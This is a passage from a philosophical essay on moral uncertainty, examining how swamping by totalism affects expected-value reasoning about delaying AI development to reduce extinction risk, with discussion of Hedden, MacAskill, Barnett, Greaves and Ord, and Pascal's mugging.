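Hedden accepts that a large multiplier might improve matters but argues that no multiplier removes the problem. Whichever one we choose, averagism will swamp totalism for smaller increases in population, and the reverse will happen for larger ones. He finds it natural that totalism should gain weight as the increase grows, since more is then at stake on totalism but not on averagism. But he objects to having to pick the point where totalism takes over, because neither theory determines that point and any choice therefore seems arbitrary.

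Hedden tentatively concludes that our uncertainty about basic moral principles does not, in any important sense, affect what we ought to do. On this view, someone with 2% credence in totalism should do whatever the true moral theory requires, even if she has no idea which theory that is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers find this implausible, because we cannot easily discover the true principles but still have to decide.

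The case looks different if we replace averagism with presentism. Suppose the 6 billion are the people now alive, each of them loses half their happiness, and 18 billion new people live at the same reduced level. The policy is then worse by 3 billion × x on presentism but still better by 6 billion × x on totalism, so on the agreement premise the stake ratio is 2. A person should refuse if her credence in presentism is above two thirds, and that threshold doesn't seem crazy.

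Totalism still swamps presentism if the population increase is large enough. If the population rose to 606 billion, she would have to be more than 99% confident in presentism to refuse. But if the agreement premise is true, the point at which totalism determines her choice is no longer arbitrary, because the common unit does not depend on how many people there are. Hedden's case is therefore strong evidence against the simple way of comparing totalism with averagism, but much weaker evidence against the shared scale for totalism and presentism. MacAskill and colleagues point out more generally that a single case can show at most that two particular theories are not comparable.

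### Are living people a rounding error?

Barnett made a similar complaint about AI in 2026, in comments on Bostrom's paper. Many people had told him that speeding up AI would be wrong even if the risk were low, because so many potential people are at stake. He replied that if each potential person gets significant weight, the billions of people alive today count for almost nothing against more than 10²³ potential people. He considers this ghastly, and would reject it even if he thought the risks of acceleration were higher.

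On the agreement premise, though, totalism does not reduce the weight of anyone alive. A year of Rosa's life counts as one life-year however many people come later. Only the present generation's share of the total shrinks. The deaths in the one-year delay amount to about 1.2% of later generations' expected gain, which is small but too large to ignore. If the future is a century of the settled supercluster, the figure is less than one part in 100 billion, and Barnett's description is fair.

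Presentism also gives each person a tiny share of the total. Rosa is one of 8 billion people, and nobody concludes from this that her life hardly matters. Barnett could answer that the other 8 billion exist and have something to lose, while potential people do not. This serious objection is to counting potential people at all, so it would apply even if there were only a few of them.

It also gives us a reason to have less credence in totalism, and swamping can make such reasons almost irrelevant. With the ratio of 92, they still matter. If Barnett persuaded someone to lower her credence in totalism from 10% to 1%, she should switch from supporting the delay to opposing it. With the settled supercluster, he would have to get her credence below about 1 in 130 billion, and it is hard to imagine a moral argument doing that.

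### Igniting the atmosphere

MacAskill and colleagues accept the swamping and defend it with an example. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, setting off a fusion reaction among nitrogen nuclei that would spread and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done extensive calculations, this hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. More than two billion people were alive, so even a one-in-a-million chance meant more than 2,000 expected deaths.

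Nobody would infer from this that the destruction of the planet would be less catastrophic than it seemed. Similarly, MacAskill and colleagues argue that if more is at stake on one moral theory than on another, we should represent it that way. The point of expected moral value is to take account of stakes as well as probabilities. If it still seems wrong to base the decision on a remote possibility, they think the fault may lie in maximising expectations. That problem also arises when all the uncertainty is factual, so in their view it has "nothing to do with intertheoretic comparisons".

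This is a good reply to the argument that a comparison must be false because it leads to swamping, but it gives no independent reason to think the comparison is true. A physicist who thought Teller was wrong could still agree with him about how bad destroying the planet would be, and weigh that against the benefits of the test in a single unit. Someone torn between totalism and presentism may know exactly how many future lives are at stake and still be unsure how to compare their value on one theory with the value of present lives on the other. If she thought a present year was worth ten times as much on presentism as on totalism, no measurement could show she was wrong.

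Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, identifies another difference. Strange factual claims usually fit the evidence worse than ordinary ones or need more complicated explanations. But an amplified moral theory is as simple as the original and gives the same verdicts for the same reasons. Baker concludes that our main reason to doubt the amplified theory is raw intuition, which is not enough to rule out every extreme version.

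For example, someone might give 90% of her credence in totalism to the ordinary version, 9% to a version on which everything matters ten times as much, 0.9% to one on which everything matters a hundred times as much, and so on. Each version then adds 0.9 to the average value of a life-year, so the average is infinite. If she did the same for presentism, her stake ratio would be undefined. She can avoid this by letting her credence fall faster than the stakes rise, but evidence about the world gives her little reason to do so. The problem is most serious for a universal scale, which treats every amplified version as a separate theory.

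In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins traces swamping to the values we put into the calculation. He would have us ask how much we desire an option, supposing that a theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. Supposing totalism, someone might want the delay ten times as strongly as she would want to avoid it supposing presentism. Her stake ratio would be 10, and she would need about 9% credence in totalism to favour the delay. This would reduce the swamping, but if she also accepted the agreement premise, she would have to explain why her desires did not match the ratio of 92.

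### Burning cats, a mugger and home insurance

Greaves and Ord agree that swamping sometimes shows that a decision rule is wrong. Suppose someone is well over 99.9999% confident that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad, but has a tiny credence in a theory on which it is good. If it is good enough on that theory, burning cats has the higher expected moral value. Greaves and Ord think we should reject any rule that implies this.

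Factual uncertainty can lead to equally absurd results. In Pascal's mugging, a case adapted from Bostrom, an unarmed man asks for your wallet and promises to use his secret powers to give you any finite amount of utility in return. If the wallet is worth 1 unit to you and the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion, you can ask for 2 trillion units. Handing over the wallet then has an expected gain of 2 − 1 = 1 unit. If you trust him less, you can ask for more.

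But we should not stop using expected value because of this. It explains well why people insure their homes, even though the chance they will ever make a claim is well under 1%. Greaves and Ord therefore recommend changing the rule only for extremely low probabilities of extremely high stakes.

They give two reasons why extinction risk is more like insurance than like the mugging. First, credence in the cat-burning theory should be well under 0.0001%, far below their minimum of about 1% for totalism and similar theories. Second, the totalist recommendation is not repugnant. Most people already think human extinction would be very bad, so following totalism in the choice between Safe and Risky overrides only a mild preference for Risky.

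Greaves and Ord are less comfortable with what expected moral value implies about the Repugnant Conclusion. For any world, however good, some vast population whose lives are barely above the averaged critical level has higher expected moral value, even if credence in totalism is minute. This is partly, they suggest, because the original world is only modestly better on most rival theories, while on totalism the vast population can be better by any amount. But they think this case may be much closer to Pascal's mugging, and that it is a more plausible reason to reject expected moral value, at least in such extreme cases.

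Greaves and Ord also make a larger concession when they write that it "does not seem unreasonable" to reject expected moral value because of the result about extinction alone. They have not argued against doing so, though they think it leaves a serious question about what to use instead. They doubt that anyone can keep expected moral value and avoid all swamping just by having very little credence in totalism.

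Equal-say rules avoid swamping but give up the shared scale. Bounded value functions also avoid it, but they give up totalism's linearity, the claim that each extra life adds as much value as the last. Baker adds that a bounded theory would be a rival to totalism, so anyone who kept some credence in the unbounded version would still face swamping.

We could also ignore very small probabilities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument against this. Suppose we can either give an extra year of life to one of a million people, chosen at random, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a year and a day. The second option gives every person slightly better prospects, so there is a strong case for choosing it, even though it will almost certainly benefit nobody. The argument is harder to apply to future generations, because people who will exist only if humanity survives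 may not have prospects we can compare in this way.

### Where a one-year delay falls

An AI catastrophe is more likely than the mugger having secret powers. Bostrom finds that existing people should often accept even high probabilities of catastrophe, a result that would be unnecessary if the probabilities were negligible. But the relevant probability for the delay is the amount by which it lowers the risk, which is 0.1 percentage points in the example. For someone with 2% credence in totalism, the chance that totalism is true and the delay prevents extinction is 0.02 × 0.001, or 1 in 50,000.

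That is probably far below the chance of a claim on home insurance. But in the choice between Safe and Risky, the corresponding chance is 0.02 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 5 million, and Greaves and Ord still compare it to insurance. In their argument, they consider only the credence in totalism and leave out the small probability that Safe makes a difference. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would ignore the benefit of Safe to future people, but not the benefit of the delay.

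With a ratio of 92, the decision can also still depend on one's credence in totalism. At 2% credence, the delay has an expected gain of about 64 billion life-years. At 1%, it has an expected loss of about 6 billion. In Pascal's mugging, by contrast, the mugger can always offset more doubt by promising a larger reward.

Insurance also differs from the delay because house fires are mostly independent of one another, so an insurer with many customers can expect to pay out at a fairly predictable rate. Totalism is either true for every decision or false for all of them. If it is false, a society that repeatedly accepts delays because it might be true will lose every time. Teller's hypothesis was similar, since if nitrogen could not sustain the reaction in one test, it presumably could not in the next. Yet a 2% chance of igniting the atmosphere would have been an excellent reason to postpone the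 tests. A low credence can therefore deserve weight even if repeating the choice would never make the gains more likely.

The comparison with insurance is weakest on what present people give up. Choosing Safe takes about five weeks of life from each of them. On Bostrom's assumptions, 62 million people lose 1,400 years each because of the delay, and someone with 98% credence in the person-affecting view thinks the delay is very probably not worth that loss. This objection is much stronger than a mild preference. Delaying still isn't like burning cats for fun, because lowering the risk of extinction is a serious reason to delay even on the person-affecting view, though not a sufficient one in the example.

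The case for delay can also come to resemble the mugging if the future might be very large. Suppose humanity, if it survives, has a one-in-a-million chance of settling the supercluster for a century. This would add 10¹⁹ life-years to the expected future, over a thousand times as many as a million years on Earth would contain, and raise the stake ratio to about 130,000. But for someone with 2% credence in totalism, nearly all of that extra stake depends on a combination of events with a probability of 1 in 50 billion. If she ignores chances that small, her ratio returns to 92, and she should still favour the delay.
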